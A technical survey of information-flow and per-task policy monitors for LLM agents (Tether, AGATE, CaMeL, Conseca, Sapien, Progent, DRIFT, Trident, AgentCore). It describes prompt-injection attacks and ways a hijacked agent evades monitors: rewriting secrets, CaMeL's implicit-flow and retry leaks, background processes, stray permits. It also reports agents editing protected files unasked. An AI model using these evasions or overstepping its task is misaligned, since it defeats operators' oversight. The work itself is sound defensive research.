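FIDES and CaMeL assume that each tool has a known effect, but a coding agent often has one very general tool, a command line, where a single command can read and change many files. *Tether* (2026) applies labels to this kind of agent. Its monitor stores a label σ(*f*) for each file *f* and a label *T* for the agent's context. The table gives the main update rules, slightly simplified.

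| Action | Update | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Read *f* into the context | *T* becomes *T* ⊔ σ(*f*) | The model has now seen the contents. |
| Write to *f* from the context | σ(*f*) becomes σ(*f*) ⊔ *T* | The new text may draw on anything the model has seen. |
| Copy *f* to *g* | σ(*g*) becomes σ(*f*) | The data moves without passing through the model. |
| Merge several files into *g* | σ(*g*) becomes the join of their labels | *g* may contain data from all of them. |
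| Delete *f* | σ(*f*) becomes the least restrictive label | Nothing is left to protect. |

For copies and merges, the monitor also joins in a label belonging to the destination folder.

In the paper's main example, an agent must not upload a company's sensitive server inventory to an outside website, but it may upload ordinary status reports there. The report file and the agent's context both start as public.

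| Step | Command | Label that matters | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | upload report.txt | report.txt is public | allow |
| 2 | copy servers.csv to report.txt | report.txt becomes sensitive | allow |
| 3 | upload report.txt | report.txt is sensitive | refuse |
| 4 | copy a public template to status.txt | status.txt becomes public | allow |
| 5 | upload status.txt | status.txt is public | allow |

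Steps 1 and 3 are identical commands. A session lock triggered by the copy would also have blocked step 5. If the agent moves the inventory through a temporary file first, the label goes with it and the monitor still blocks the upload. Unlike a session flag, a file's label can become less restrictive again. Copying the public template over report.txt would replace the file's sensitive contents, and the agent could then upload it.

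Without labels on files, a rule has to list every copying step, and the list grows quickly. If *m* different actions can copy data, a rule covering chains of up to *k* copies needs

*m* + *m*² + … + *m*ᵏ

patterns. With three such actions and up to four copies, that makes 120, and a fifth copy evades them all. A broader rule could refuse to upload any file written after the agent opened the inventory, but it would also refuse the harmless status.txt.

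The agent keeps this freedom only while it moves the inventory without looking at it. If it prints the inventory, *T* becomes sensitive and stays sensitive. The fuller version of the upload rule checks *T* as well as the file's label, so it then refuses every upload to the outside website. Even a script that reads the inventory and prints only "OK" makes *T* sensitive, because Tether treats any printed output as if it contained the files the script read. FIDES could make an exception for an answer that short. Tether's policy language has no action for lowering a label, although its designers say one would be easy to add.

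### Running a command before allowing it

A monitor can't reliably predict what a command will do from its text, since the command might start a script that does almost anything. Tether first runs the command in a disposable sandbox, then decides whether to keep the results.

1. The command sees the machine's real files, but any changes go into a temporary layer on top of them.
2. A tracer records the command's requests to the operating system, such as opening a file or connecting to a server. A local proxy holds each outgoing network request.
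3. Tether translates these low-level events into actions such as "copy" and "upload". If a program reads one file and then writes another, for example, it records a copy. If a program reads a file and then contacts a server, it records an upload.
4. The monitor checks the actions against the policy. If it allows them all, Tether applies the file changes to the real machine. Otherwise it throws the temporary layer away.

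This avoids a problem with checking results after a call, when a payment may already have gone out. If a command breaks a rule partway through, Tether can still discard the file changes it made in the sandbox. Tether can't take back a network request it permitted earlier in the command, because the proxy has to release the request before the command can receive a reply.

The translation in step 3 deliberately overestimates how data moves. If a program reads a.txt and then writes b.txt, Tether treats b.txt as containing data from a.txt, because it can't determine from outside the program whether the two are related. This over-approximation causes some false blocks to avoid missing a real flow. For example, a search through every folder on the machine commonly opens secret files along with the rest, and Tether then treats the agent as having read the secrets, even if the search found nothing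 in them.

Machine-checked proofs about Tether's policy cover the translated actions but not the translation itself, so a mistake in the translation could still let an attack through. To find such mistakes, the designers had another model try to steal a sensitive file or change a protected one. It succeeded in 40 percent of attempts against an early version, which had missed hard links, a way of giving one file two names. After two rounds of fixes, none of its attempts succeeded.

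### What Tether blocked

The designers replayed recorded runs from two collections of coding tasks paired with harmful side tasks. Tether blocked all 344 in-scope harmful runs. It also blocked 5 of 218 harmless runs in the first collection (2.3 percent) and 69 of 1,372 in the second (5.0 percent). In 50 of these 74 cases, the agent had edited a protected file without being asked to, and in another 7 it had contacted a server that the task didn't mention. The designers consider those 57 refusals correct. The remaining 17 came from over-approximation, mostly broad searches.

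For comparison, they gave the same runs to Auto Mode, a setting in Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code that uses a language model to judge each command.

| Monitor | Harmful runs blocked | Harmless runs blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Tether | 344 of 344 (100%) | 74 of 1,590 (4.7%) |
| Auto Mode, default rules | 315 of 344 (91.6%) | 155 of 1,590 (9.7%) |
| Auto Mode, given Tether's policy | 307 of 344 (89.2%) | 55 of 1,590 (3.5%) |

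The designers counted a run as "in scope" only if every action happened in the foreground, the tracer could capture it, and Tether had a rule for its effect. That excludes programs left running in the background and anything stored in or read from a database. It also excludes attacks that depend on meaning, such as writing a malicious line of code into a file that the agent is supposed to edit. Attacks and tasks that depend on meaning make up 28.2 percent of runs in the first collection and 22.1 percent in the second, by the designers' count. No monitor of this type could judge them, but a language model might, so the comparison with Auto Mode covers only the cases where Tether is strongest.

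Tether can at least detect background programs and databases. A stricter Tether policy blocks them or asks the user, which would intercept another 36.3 percent of runs in the first collection and 71.5 percent in the second. This closes the gap that an attacker could use, but many ordinary programming tasks need a database.

The false-block rates are probably optimistic too. The designers tested drafts of the policy on benchmark runs and revised them until they no longer blocked too many harmless runs. They also set each task's labels and permitted servers from its description. A company with new tasks would have to repeat that work, and its first attempt would probably block more harmless runs. Even a low rate is noticeable when attacks are rare. If 1 run in 1,000 is harmful and the monitor blocks 5 percent of the harmless runs, it stops about 50 harmless runs for every attack.

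### Matching copied text

A monitor can look for data in what the agent sends out, instead of following the data through each step. *AGATE* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes such a monitor. When the agent reads a file or web page, AGATE stores fingerprints of short stretches of the text and records where the text came from. When the agent later proposes to send something out, AGATE compares the outgoing text with the fingerprints. It also keeps a list of protected file paths from the start of the session, so a rule can cover a file that the agent has not yet opened.

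AGATE separates permission for an action from permission for the data in it. In the paper's opening example, written maintenance instructions tell an agent to copy a "deployment check" value from a local file into a domain's public DNS record. The agent may read the file and update DNS records, but the value is really the server's password. Even if an operator has approved the DNS tool, AGATE still checks the data in the call.

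A monitor can use fingerprints to recognize a secret after the model has read it, without assuming that everything the model writes contains it. That could avoid many of the false blocks caused by labelling the whole context. But the method fails when the text changes. Zhang and colleagues found that rewriting a parameter got past the check, and a hijacked agent can easily rewrite a password, such as by spelling it backwards. Matching also catches legitimate reuse. AGATE refused at least one call in 6 of 11 harmless file-processing scenarios, which is a small sample but a poor result for work that is largely moving text between files.

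### Influence without copying

Private data can affect what an agent does without appearing in anything it sends. If an agent emails the bank only when the user's balance is low, the email reveals that the balance is low, even if it contains only the word "hello". Wang and colleagues make the same distinction in their survey, recording content derived from a source separately from the source's influence on a decision.

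CaMeL is designed to catch this. If a program sends an email only when a private condition holds, the interpreter treats the email as private too. Garby and colleagues found that a slightly longer program defeats the check. Here is a version of their example:

```
low = True
rich = True
if balance > 10000:
    low = False
if low:
    rich = False
if rich:
    send_email(recipient=outsider, text="hello")
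```

CaMeL makes a variable's label more restrictive only when the program actually changes the variable.

| Balance | After the first test | After the second test | Email |
|---|---|---|---|
| over 10,000 | low is False and private | rich is still True and public | sent |
| 10,000 or less | low is still True and public | rich is False and public | not sent |

In both cases, `rich` is labeled public even though its value reveals the balance, so the interpreter treats the email as depending only on public data and allows it. An injected email can't make CaMeL's main model write such a program, because that model never reads emails. The flaw matters if the main model is hijacked or the person making the request is the attacker.

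Retries can also leak information. When a program breaks a rule, CaMeL's main model can try again with a new program, and the interpreter does not label the first one's failure, so each attempt can reveal the answer to one yes-or-no question about a secret. Twenty attempts would be enough to find a balance of up to about a million dollars, to the nearest dollar. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) gives a simpler case, a loop whose number of requests to a website equals a secret number, so anyone with the site's access log can learn the number by counting the requests. It suggests capping such loops, combining the requests into one, or asking the user before any call that changes something.

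FIDES's guarantee covers data that the agent copies into a call. An outsider who can see which tools the agent uses may still learn a little from its choices, and FIDES does not try to prevent this. Costa and colleagues considered a stronger guarantee, under which private data could not affect anything public. They rejected it because the monitor would have to refuse nearly every public action after the agent had used a tool that might read private data, much as a session lock does.

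Garby and colleagues accept more of that drawback. Their language stops a program that tries to add to a public conversation inside a branch that depends on a secret. It also labels error messages, so any program corrected after a failed attempt would be untrusted. Randori avoids this by letting the model practise on simulated tools first and run the finished program once on the real ones. The researchers proved that labelled data can't influence less restricted results in their language, except where a program openly declares an exception or where a secret may affect whether the program finishes.

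## Policies written for a single task by a language model

Operators can write locks, unlock rules and label checks in advance when they know what an agent is for, but a general-purpose assistant has no fixed job. A call to send_money is correct if the user asked for a refund but theft if the user asked for a summary of the inbox. Any fixed policy has to either allow payments, which lets money be stolen during the summary task, or forbid them, which blocks the refund.

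Tsai and Bagdasarian (2025), in *Contextual Agent Security*, proposed writing a new policy for every request. Ideally a security expert would write each one, but no company could afford that, so their system, Conseca, uses a second language model, the policy writer. This model reads the user's request, the tools' documentation and some context that the developer trusts, such as the user's list of email addresses. Ordinary code then enforces the policy.

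In one of their examples, Alice asks her assistant to answer urgent work emails. The policy writer produces rules with reasons attached.

| Tool | Rule | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| send_email | The sender contains "alice", the recipient contains "@work.com" and the subject contains "urgent". | Alice needs to send urgent replies to people on her work list. |
| delete_email | never | The task involves no deletion. |

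The reasons are included so that a person can audit the policy, but here the first rule is looser than its reason. It accepts any address that contains "@work.com", including eve@work.com.example.net, and someone who read only the reason would miss this. Tsai and Bagdasarian leave it to experts to check that the rules match their reasons.

In a test of Conseca with Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model from 2024, the agent completed an average of 12.0 out of 20 file and email tasks, compared with 14.0 without a policy and none under a fixed policy that forbade all changes. The test also included a planted email asking the reader to forward messages about security vulnerabilities. Conseca blocked the forwarding in every task except one, in which the user had asked the agent to perform the tasks in urgent emails. A single planted email is a weak test of security, but the result shows that the policy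 changed with the user's request.

Conseca checks each call separately, so if it allows an agent to send one email, it can't stop the agent from sending a thousand. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) raises a related objection, that a hijacked agent could work out what the policy probably allows and combine permitted actions into an attack. Tsai and Bagdasarian had already suggested rules about sequences of actions as future work, and both later helped build Sapien, which includes such rules.

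Google now uses the design in Gemini Enterprise, its platform for company agents, according to UMass Amherst's *Bagdasarian's Contextual Agent Security Adopted in Google Cloud Gemini Enterprise*. Google Cloud's *Semantic governance overview* describes a service in which operators write rules in plain language and an engine refuses any call that violates them or departs from the user's intent.

### Sapien's policy language

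A Sapien policy is a regular expression, a compact notation for a set of sequences. Programmers mostly use regular expressions to search text, but a Sapien policy describes sequences of tool calls instead of letters. Tiffany and colleagues extend the notation with ways to save results, check arguments and leave part of the policy for later.

| Notation | What it permits |
|---|---|
| `a . b` | *a*, then *b* |
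| `a + b` | either *a* or *b* |
| `a*` | *a* any number of times, including none |
| `a \|\| b` | both *a* and *b*, with their steps interleaved in any order |
| `a@x` | *a*, saving its arguments and result under the name *x* |
| `a(k="v")` | *a*, if its argument *k* is exactly "v" |
| `a(k=PREDICATE(p))` | *a*, if the function *p* accepts the argument *k* |
| `defer(g)` | the calls allowed by a smaller policy that the policy writer adds during the task |

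Interleaving keeps policies short when a request contains several independent jobs. Two jobs with *m* and *n* steps can interleave in

(*m* + *n*)! / (*m*! *n*!)

different orders. Two jobs of two steps each have 6 possible orders, and three such jobs have 90. Without this operator, the policy would have to list them all or force the agent to follow one.

The policy writer produces the expression along with short Python functions that check arguments. These functions can use any saved result. If the policy saves a repeated call, such as `(read_email@emails)*`, then `emails` is a list of every email the agent has read so far. A function can then allow the agent to forward a message only if it is on that list and came from Acme.

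If the user asks the agent to email Alice a summary of notes.md, a function can check the recipient in code, but not whether the summary is faithful. For that, the function can ask a second language model, the judge, a yes-or-no question and refuse the call if the answer is no, even if the other rules would allow it. The judge sees only the file and the draft email, so an attacker has less text through which to influence it. A malicious line in notes.md might still cause the judge to answer yes wrongly, but the email could go only to Alice, because the judge can't override the policy's other rules.

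### Two inbox tasks, step by step

Suppose the user asks the assistant to forward Acme's invoice to accounting and to answer Bob's question. Tiffany and colleagues use this request to show how Sapien enforces a policy. In their notation, the policy could be:

```
(search_emails@inv
   . forward_email(email_id=PREDICATE(is_acme_invoice),
                   to="accounting@corp.com"))
||
(search_emails@bob
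   . reply_email(email_id=PREDICATE(is_bobs_question)))
```

The policy checks the messages that the searches return. It doesn't restrict the search terms, because the agent could reasonably search for either "Acme" or "invoice". The function is_acme_invoice accepts a message only if it is an invoice from Acme and appears in the results saved as *inv*. The other function makes the same checks for Bob's question and the results saved as *bob*.

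Sapien turns the expression into an automaton. Each half of the policy has three stages: not started, searched and finished. These are labelled L₀, L₁ and L₂ for the invoice and R₀, R₁ and R₂ for Bob, which makes nine combined states. Schneider's monitor could determine its state directly from the calls so far, but here a search could belong to either half. Sapien therefore tracks every possibility as a configuration, which consists of a state and the results saved on the way to it.

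| Call | Active configurations afterwards |
|---|---|
| none yet | (L₀, R₀), nothing saved |
| *c*₁: search for "Bob", which finds message 7 | (L₁, R₀) with *inv* = *c*₁ |
| | (L₀, R₁) with *bob* = *c*₁ |
| *c*₂: search for "Acme", which finds message 9 | (L₁, R₁) with *inv* = *c*₁ and *bob* = *c*₂ |
| | (L₁, R₁) with *inv* = *c*₂ and *bob* = *c*₁ |
| forward message 9 to accounting | (L₂, R₁) with *inv* = *c*₂ and *bob* = *c*₁ |
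| reply to message 7 | (L₂, R₂) with *inv* = *c*₂ and *bob* = *c*₁ |

After the second search, both configurations are in the same state, but with the saved results swapped between *inv* and *bob*. An ordinary automaton would merge them, losing the record of which search found the invoice. When the agent forwards message 9, the check succeeds only in the configuration where *inv* holds the results of the Acme search, so Sapien allows the call and discards the other configuration. The reply to message 7 then passes because *bob* holds the results of the search that found it.

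The monitor refuses a call if no active configuration permits it. If the agent tried to forward message 9 straight after the first search, the check would fail because the only results saved as *inv* would be Bob's. Forwarding the invoice to any address other than accounting fails in every configuration. Once the agent has finished both jobs, the automaton has no moves left, so a hijacked agent can't reply to Bob again.

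The same strictness could easily cause a false block. The policy allows one search for each job, so if the search for "Acme" finds nothing, the agent can't try "invoice" unless it gives up its search for Bob. Letting each job repeat its search would fix this, but then each of *n* searches could belong to either job, which gives as many as 2ⁿ configurations, or 1,024 after ten searches. A better policy would put one repeated search before both jobs and save all results in one list.

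### Why the policy writer doesn't read the inbox

Tiffany and colleagues argue that using one language model to write rules that restrain another is not circular, because the two models have very different jobs. The agent may take dozens of steps and reads text from strangers along the way. The policy writer translates one request into rules and sees only that request and the tools' documentation. It finishes before the agent opens the inbox, so instructions that an attacker plants in an email can't influence it.

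Untrusted data still affects which calls pass. The monitor uses the search results to decide whether message 9 is an invoice, and a stranger may have written that message. But the data is only an input to an existing check, so the agent might forward a forged invoice to accounting, but no email can change the rule that invoices go there.

This reasoning rules out one cause of bad policies, an attacker steering the model that writes them, but the model can also misinterpret the request or write faulty code. Some requests are too vague for any policy to allow only what the user intended. If the user says "reply to Bob" and an attacker has also written under the name Bob, the policy permits a reply to either. Most of the policies were still good enough to be useful in Tiffany and colleagues' tests, where Sapien's policies ruled out 93 to 95 percent of attacks on AgentDojo, assuming a fully hijacked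 agent.

Isolation also has a drawback, since the policy writer has to predict what the data will look like. One policy required the name "London Luxury Hotel", as the user had written it, but the database listed the hotel as "London Luxury", so the monitor refused a legitimate call.

Giving the policy writer more context would reduce such mistakes, but it would also let attackers influence the policy. Tsai and Bagdasarian point out that a policy writer with access to the user's contacts can allow email to one team's address instead of to anyone at the company. However, an email address can be long enough to contain an instruction. Their prototype also trusts file names, and an attacker can choose the name of an attachment that the user saves.

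Even Sapien's short list of inputs has two weak points. Tiffany and colleagues assume that suppliers document their tools honestly, which may not be true when a user installs a tool from an unknown supplier. They also treat the whole request as the user's own words, so if a user pastes in a stranger's email, any instructions in the email reach the policy writer.

### When the user delegates to a document

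Some requests barely specify what the agent should do. If Bob asks his assistant to do the tasks on his list at todo.io/bob, the policy writer can infer only that the agent has to open that page. Tsai and Bagdasarian call such requests a fundamental limit of Conseca, because the right policy depends on text that the policy writer isn't allowed to read.

Sapien leaves a hole in the policy, which it fills later:

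```
get_page(url="todo.io/bob")@todo . defer(gen_todo)
```

1. At first, the monitor allows only the call that fetches the page.
2. The agent then asks Sapien to fill the hole. The function gen_todo, which the policy writer produced at the start, combines the words "Do these tasks" with the text of the page.
3. The policy writer treats this as a new request and writes a smaller policy for it.
4. Sapien inserts the new policy into the hole, and the agent continues.

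Once the agent has read a to-do list that says to forward Acme's invoice and email Alice a summary of notes.md, it may send those two messages and no others. A fixed allow-list of tools handles such requests badly. In one AgentDojo task with an emailed to-do list, the model that wrote the allow-list left out send_email because the user hadn't mentioned sending anything, and the task failed when the to-do list asked for a reply. Sapien's later policy allowed send_email, but only to the person who had sent the to-do list.

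The policy writer has now read a web page, which seems to break the isolation that the argument depends on. Tiffany and colleagues reply that Bob has made the page part of his request, as if he had pasted it in. They add that an attacker who can edit Bob's list doesn't need prompt injection, because they can add "send Eve $500" as a task.

That is convincing for a list that only Bob can edit, but less so when the document mixes text from people the user trusts with text from people the user doesn't. In an example from *Trident*, Jane, the user's manager, forwards an email from a caterer, and the user asks the assistant to handle the caterer's request and pay from the team's account. An attacker has added a line saying that the caterer's bank details have changed. If Sapien filled a hole with this email, the false bank details would become part of the policy writer's instructions. Tiffany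 and colleagues account for this risk in their own tests by assuming that any hole filled with text an attacker could influence allows every tool call.

*Trident* sorts requests by how much they leave to the content.

| Dependence on content | Example | What a policy can fix in advance |
|---|---|---|
| none | Tell Jane I'll be 15 minutes late. | every action |
| partial | Finish the catering tasks in Jane's email. | whose email it is, what it concerns and perhaps which account pays |
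| full | Do what Jane's email says. | only where to look |

When the user only asks the agent to do what an email says, no policy can always separate the user's intention from an attacker's, because the user has expressed no other intention. For tasks that depend only partly on a document, a system can do better than giving the whole document to the model that writes the policy.

### What the policy writer may read later

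Designers disagree most about what the policy writer may read once the agent has started work. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) lets it read tool results and checks the rules it then proposes. *DRIFT* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) hides tool results from the model that approves changes but shows it which tools the agent has called. Trident's policy writer may read only further instructions from the user.

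| System | Read before the agent starts | Read afterwards | How permissions can grow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conseca | request, tool documentation, context the developer trusts | nothing | They can't. |
| Sapien | request, tool documentation | documents that the user delegated to | The policy writer fills a hole in the first policy. |
| Progent | request, tool descriptions | tool results | An approver accepts the new rules. |
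| DRIFT | request, tool descriptions | the sequence of tools called | Reads pass automatically, and a model judges other calls. |
| Trident | request, tool definitions, the operator's outer policy | the user's further instructions | The user confirms an amendment. |

#### Progent: any tool result, with a check on the outcome

Each Progent rule covers one tool and its arguments and does not refer to earlier calls. Earlier calls can still affect permissions, because the language model that writes the policy can revise it after each tool result. The model first decides, without seeing the result, whether a revision might be necessary. If so, it reads the result and proposes a new policy.

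The monitor then compares the two policies. Let A(*P*) be the set of all calls that policy *P* allows. A revision from *P* to *P′* is a narrowing if

A(*P′*) ⊆ A(*P*),

which means that it allows nothing new, and otherwise it is an expansion. An SMT solver, a program that can prove whether a logical formula holds for all possible values, decides which it is. Progent applies narrowings automatically but sends every expansion to an approver, which can be a person or a fixed setting. Shi and colleagues work through a request to carry out the tasks in Alice's email.

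| What the agent has just read | Proposed revision | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| the request | Allow a search for Alice's email. | first policy |
| Alice's email, which asks for a summary of recent emails on Slack | Allow reading emails, looking up the user's Slack account and posting to Slack. | expansion: needs approval |
| the user's Slack name, "alice" | Allow Slack messages only to "alice". | narrowing: automatic |
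| recent emails, one with an injection | If the injection fools the policy writer, allow send_email. | expansion: needs approval |

The guarantee is that permissions never grow without approval, even if an attacker completely controls the policy writer. It doesn't ensure that a narrower policy is correct. If an attacker could tamper with the Slack lookup, the policy writer might restrict messages to the attacker's account, and the solver would accept this because it allows nothing new. Permissions may also remain after the agent no longer needs them. The policy writer normally doesn't revise the policy after a call that only sends something, so the agent could probably post the same summary twice.

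On AgentDojo, Progent reduced the share of successful attacks from 39.9 to 1.0 percent with GPT-4o. However, the approver in this test accepted every expansion, so the solver's check couldn't stop anything, and the result depended on attacks not misleading the model that wrote the policies. Without revisions, the first policy reduced the rate to 2.5 percent. When a person reviewed the first policy and each expansion, no attack succeeded. Only 6 percent of revisions were expansions, so this took little of the reviewer's time.

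*Trident* tested Progent with harder attacks, including some written to get the policy-writing model to allow the attacker's call. When every request to expand the policy was approved, attacks succeeded in 7.0 to 41.8 percent of runs, depending on the model. Between 5.8 and 11.9 percent succeeded without any approval request that named the attacker's target. Even an attentive user could miss these attacks because, for example, a request to allow email to any recipient doesn't include the attacker's address.

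#### DRIFT: the sequence of calls but not their results

Before the agent starts, DRIFT's planner predicts which tools the task will need and lists them in order, with requirements for their arguments. If the agent departs from the list, the monitor allows any call that only reads. For a call that changes something or contacts an outsider, a second model, the validator, compares the request with the planned and actual sequences of tools. It then decides whether the agent is still working on the user's task.

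An attacker can influence the validator indirectly, even though it never reads an email, because a hijacked agent chooses the sequence of tool calls that the validator checks. Automatically approving reads is also risky when a tool fetches web pages, because web requests can leak data.

A third model, the isolator, reads each tool result and removes instructions that conflict with the request. Li and colleagues measured what each part contributes on AgentDojo, using GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024.

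| Parts in use | Tasks completed without an attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| none | 63.6% | 30.7% |
| planner | 43.2% | 2.1% |
| planner and validator | 58.5% | 5.4% |
| planner, validator and isolator | 57.3% | 1.4% |
| isolator alone | 61.5% | 9.0% |

The fixed plan stopped most attacks, but the agent completed about a third fewer tasks. Letting the validator approve departures from the plan recovered most of those tasks but more than doubled the rate of successful attacks. Adding the isolator brought that rate back down, but the isolator has to read the attacker's text. The researchers' attacks on the isolator raised the rate to only about 2 percent, though attackers who try harder could raise it further.

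On six AgentDojo tasks that ask the agent to follow instructions in a document or message, DRIFT completed 17.8 percent of runs and an undefended agent completed 25.7 percent. CaMeL, which has to write its program before the agent reads anything, completed none.

#### Trident: only what the user says

Trident's policy writer never receives tool results, refused calls or the agent's proposals. Trident excludes proposals because an agent's requests for permission reflect whatever it has read, so an attacker could indirectly shape the rules if the policy writer responded to them.

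The policy can still adapt to data through templates that the operator writes in advance. For the caterer, the policy writer selects a template that allows one payment of up to $5,000 to account *θ*, where *θ* must come from the company's own record of an approved supplier. An isolated model reads the email and identifies which of three approved suppliers sent it. The agent looks up that supplier, and the monitor fills in *θ* from the record. A payment to the attacker's new account fails because that account number came from the email. But the amount also comes from the email, so an attacker could still inflate the bill up to the cap.

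The model that plans the agent's actions doesn't read the email either. It receives only answers from fixed sets, and the monitor counts the information in each one. A yes or no counts as one bit, and a choice among three suppliers counts as log₂ 3, about 1.58 bits. If the operator allows β bits for answers and σ bits for signals such as refused calls, an attacker can choose among at most 2^(β+σ) different courses of action. The designers proved this and checked the proof by computer. The bound is loose in practice, since a task that uses 19 bits of answers and 5 bits of signals, a modest total in their tests, leaves almost 17 million possibilities. Even a single bit can do harm if it selects a harmful action that the policy permits, so preventing harm still depends mostly on the policy.

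When a call falls outside the task's policy but within the operator's outer policy, Trident usually asks the user. The user can approve that one call or describe an amendment in words. The policy writer then drafts the amendment, and the user confirms it. The designers tested this on 45 tasks, including 43 in which untrusted content determines part of the plan. They chose older models that attacks could still fool. Trident completed 54 to 74 percent of attacked runs and asked for approval about once per run. No attack succeeded when the user rejected every request that showed the attacker's call, and at most 4.8 percent succeeded when the user approved every request.

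The few successful attacks were concentrated in the three tasks with the least specific instructions, which amounted to "do what this email says". Attacks on these tasks succeeded in 13.9 to 27.8 percent of runs when the user approved every request.

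## Combining rules and checking them before use

Most agents run under several rules at once, and rules that work well separately can undermine each other. AgentCore allows a call only if at least one permit applies and no forbid does, so a gateway with no rules refuses everything. Forbids are useful even in a system that refuses by default because, as AWS's *Writing policies in natural language* explains, they guard against permits that are too broad. If one rule forbids showing highly sensitive results, a colleague who later permits access to all results can't expose the sensitive ones by mistake.

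Adding a stateless permit can only allow more calls, and adding a stateless forbid can only refuse more. With stateful rules, this holds for a single call after a given history, but not for a whole session. Suppose an operator adds a permit for read_inbox to an assistant that has the lock on send_email. If the agent then reads the inbox, it triggers the lock, and the monitor refuses emails that it would have allowed without the new permit.

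### Chains and stray permits

In AWS's chains of permits, each step after the first requires the previous one. The first step needs an unconditional permit, or the chain can never start. An unconditional permit for any later step lets the agent take that step without the previous one, because a call needs only one permit.

Two examples in AWS's documentation would interfere in this way if an operator copied both. The first allows a transfer only to an account that a balance lookup returned, and adds an unconditional permit for the lookup. The second allows a balance lookup only after a transfer, and adds an unconditional permit for transfers. Each pair works by itself. Together, the two unconditional permits allow both tools at any time, so neither condition has any effect. If the operator left out both unconditional permits, each tool would require the other to come first, so the agent could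 use neither.

Tether's language makes it harder to bypass a condition by accident. A policy has its own rules and a default verdict, and it can "require" or "grant" other policies. Tether refuses an action if any required policy or any of the policy's own rules refuses it. A granted policy matters only when none of the policy's own rules covers the action, so it can relax the default but can't override a rule. The designers' benchmark policy requires four smaller policies with 24 rules in total and allows anything that no rule covers. That default suits a coding agent that runs many harmless commands, but it lets through any dangerous action the designers didn't anticipate.

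### Two sensible rules that block every refund

Suppose an operator gives an agent two rules. One unlocks send_money after the agent calls list_transactions, and the other locks send_money after the agent reads untrusted content. Each rule is reasonable and allows some payments on its own. But if the bank's transaction list includes messages written by payers, calling list_transactions also exposes the agent to untrusted content, so the two rules together block every payment.

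Combining the two automata shows the problem. Let *t* be 1 once the agent has listed transactions and *u* be 1 once it has read untrusted content. Each combined state is a pair (*t*, *u*).

| State | After read_inbox | After list_transactions | Verdict on send_money |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0), the start | (0, 1) | (1, 1) | refuse: no lookup |
| (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (1, 1) | refuse: no lookup, and locked |
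| (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | refuse: locked |
| (1, 0) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | allow |

A payment is possible only in state (1, 0), and no call leads there. A program can find this out with a simple search:

1. Begin a list with the start state.
2. For each state on the list, add every state that an allowed call leads to.
3. Stop when there are no new states to add.
4. For each tool, check whether any listed state allows it.

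Here the list ends with three states, none of which allows send_money.

The search gets harder as rules accumulate, because *n* rules with two states each can have 2ⁿ combined states. According to AWS, AgentCore accepts up to 25 temporal policies in one engine. If each policy needed one bit, there would be about 34 million combinations, which a computer can search. But each policy may contain three temporal operators, and if each operator needed its own bit, the 75 bits would give about 4 × 10²² combinations, too many to check one by one. The real number is often smaller, because rules can share a bit and many combinations are unreachable. But names, amounts and times can take so many values that a checker has to simplify them, for instance to one genuine payer and one stranger.

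Simplifying time can give the wrong answer. If the unlock lasts for *w*₁ after the listing and the lock lasts for *w*₂, the agent can pay after a delay *d* when

*w*₂ < *d* ≤ *w*₁.

If the unlock lasts five minutes and the lock lasts 24 hours, the agent cannot pay however long it waits. If the unlock lasts an hour and the lock lasts ten minutes, the agent, hijacked or not, could pay after waiting eleven minutes. A search that ignored time would miss this.

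An operator who notices that refunds fail might add another permit for send_money, but the lock would still override it. Starting a new session clears the lock, but it also clears the lookup, and repeating the lookup triggers the lock again. Three other changes do fix the problem.

| Repair | Why refunds become possible | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| Remove payers' messages from the listing. | list_transactions now leads to (1, 0). | Payers may also control other fields, such as their displayed name. |
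| Exempt payments that match the listing from the lock. | The monitor allows a matching payment in (1, 1). | A hijacked agent can refund any recent payer, including an attacker who sent one cent. |
| Exempt payments that a person has approved. | The monitor allows an approved payment in (1, 1). | The person may approve a bad payment. |

The first repair keeps the lock intact, but it helps only if the agent hasn't already read the inbox. The second is more convenient for an assistant that handles email all day. Limiting the number of refunds would reduce its risk.

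### Rules that count the request under review

A rule that forbids a payment if one was requested in the last minute refuses every payment, because AgentCore counts the request under review. Counting that request can also make a permit remove a restriction. Suppose an operator wants a person to approve the first email to each customer but lets the agent send follow-ups freely. One permit allows approved emails. Another allows send_email if the agent has already requested an email to the same address. The first email's own request meets this condition, so the agent never needs approval. The second permit should instead check for a response from send_email, which exists only after an earlier email has gone out.

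Self-reference also shifts counts by one. Suppose three payments have completed, the agent proposes a fourth, and the operator wants to refuse it.

| What the rule counts | Count at the fourth payment | Correct condition for the forbid |
|---|---|---|
| requests | 4 | more than 3 |
| responses | 3 | at least 3 |

Swapping the two conditions would allow only two payments when counting requests, and four when counting responses.

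### Changing the rules during a session

Changing a stateful rule in AgentCore forces open sessions to restart with an empty history. According to AWS, the next request that uses an old session identifier fails with an HTTP 409 error. Letting old sessions continue under the old rules would avoid the interruption, but a faulty rule would stay in force in those sessions.

When an operator tightens a rule in response to an attack, ending sessions also resets their spending totals. A session that has used $55,000 of a $60,000 allowance starts again from zero, and a hijacked agent gets a new allowance if the application automatically reconnects it. The operator should first stop the agent or block payments outright. A stateless forbid could block the payments, but AWS's pages are inconsistent about whether adding one would also end sessions. The documentation mentions only adding or updating a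 temporal policy as ending sessions, while AWS's banking walkthrough says that any policy change does.

### What a computer can prove about a policy

Cedar's stateless rules contain no loops and depend on a single request, which makes them easy to translate into logical formulas. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* describes Cedar Analysis, a tool that checks such formulas for every possible request at once. AgentCore runs the tool on the whole rule set when an operator attaches it to a gateway, and rejects the change if the tool finds an error. Cedar Analysis can also compare an old rule set with a new one.

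| What it detects | AWS's example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A rule that never applies | Permit refunds for customers who are both Gold and Platinum. | The author probably meant "or". |
| A rule that always applies | Permit discounts on orders of at least 100 items or fewer than 100. | Every order qualifies. |
| A forbid that cancels a permit | Permit Gold refunds under $100, but forbid Gold and Platinum refunds under $500. | No Gold customer can get a refund. |
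| The effect of an edit | Exclude limited editions from a discount only above 200 items, instead of always. | The rules are looser: an order for 73 now qualifies. |

To find the cancelled permit, the tool looks for a request that satisfies the permit and avoids the forbid:

tier = Gold ∧ amount < 100 ∧ ¬(tier ∈ {Gold, Platinum} ∧ amount < 500).

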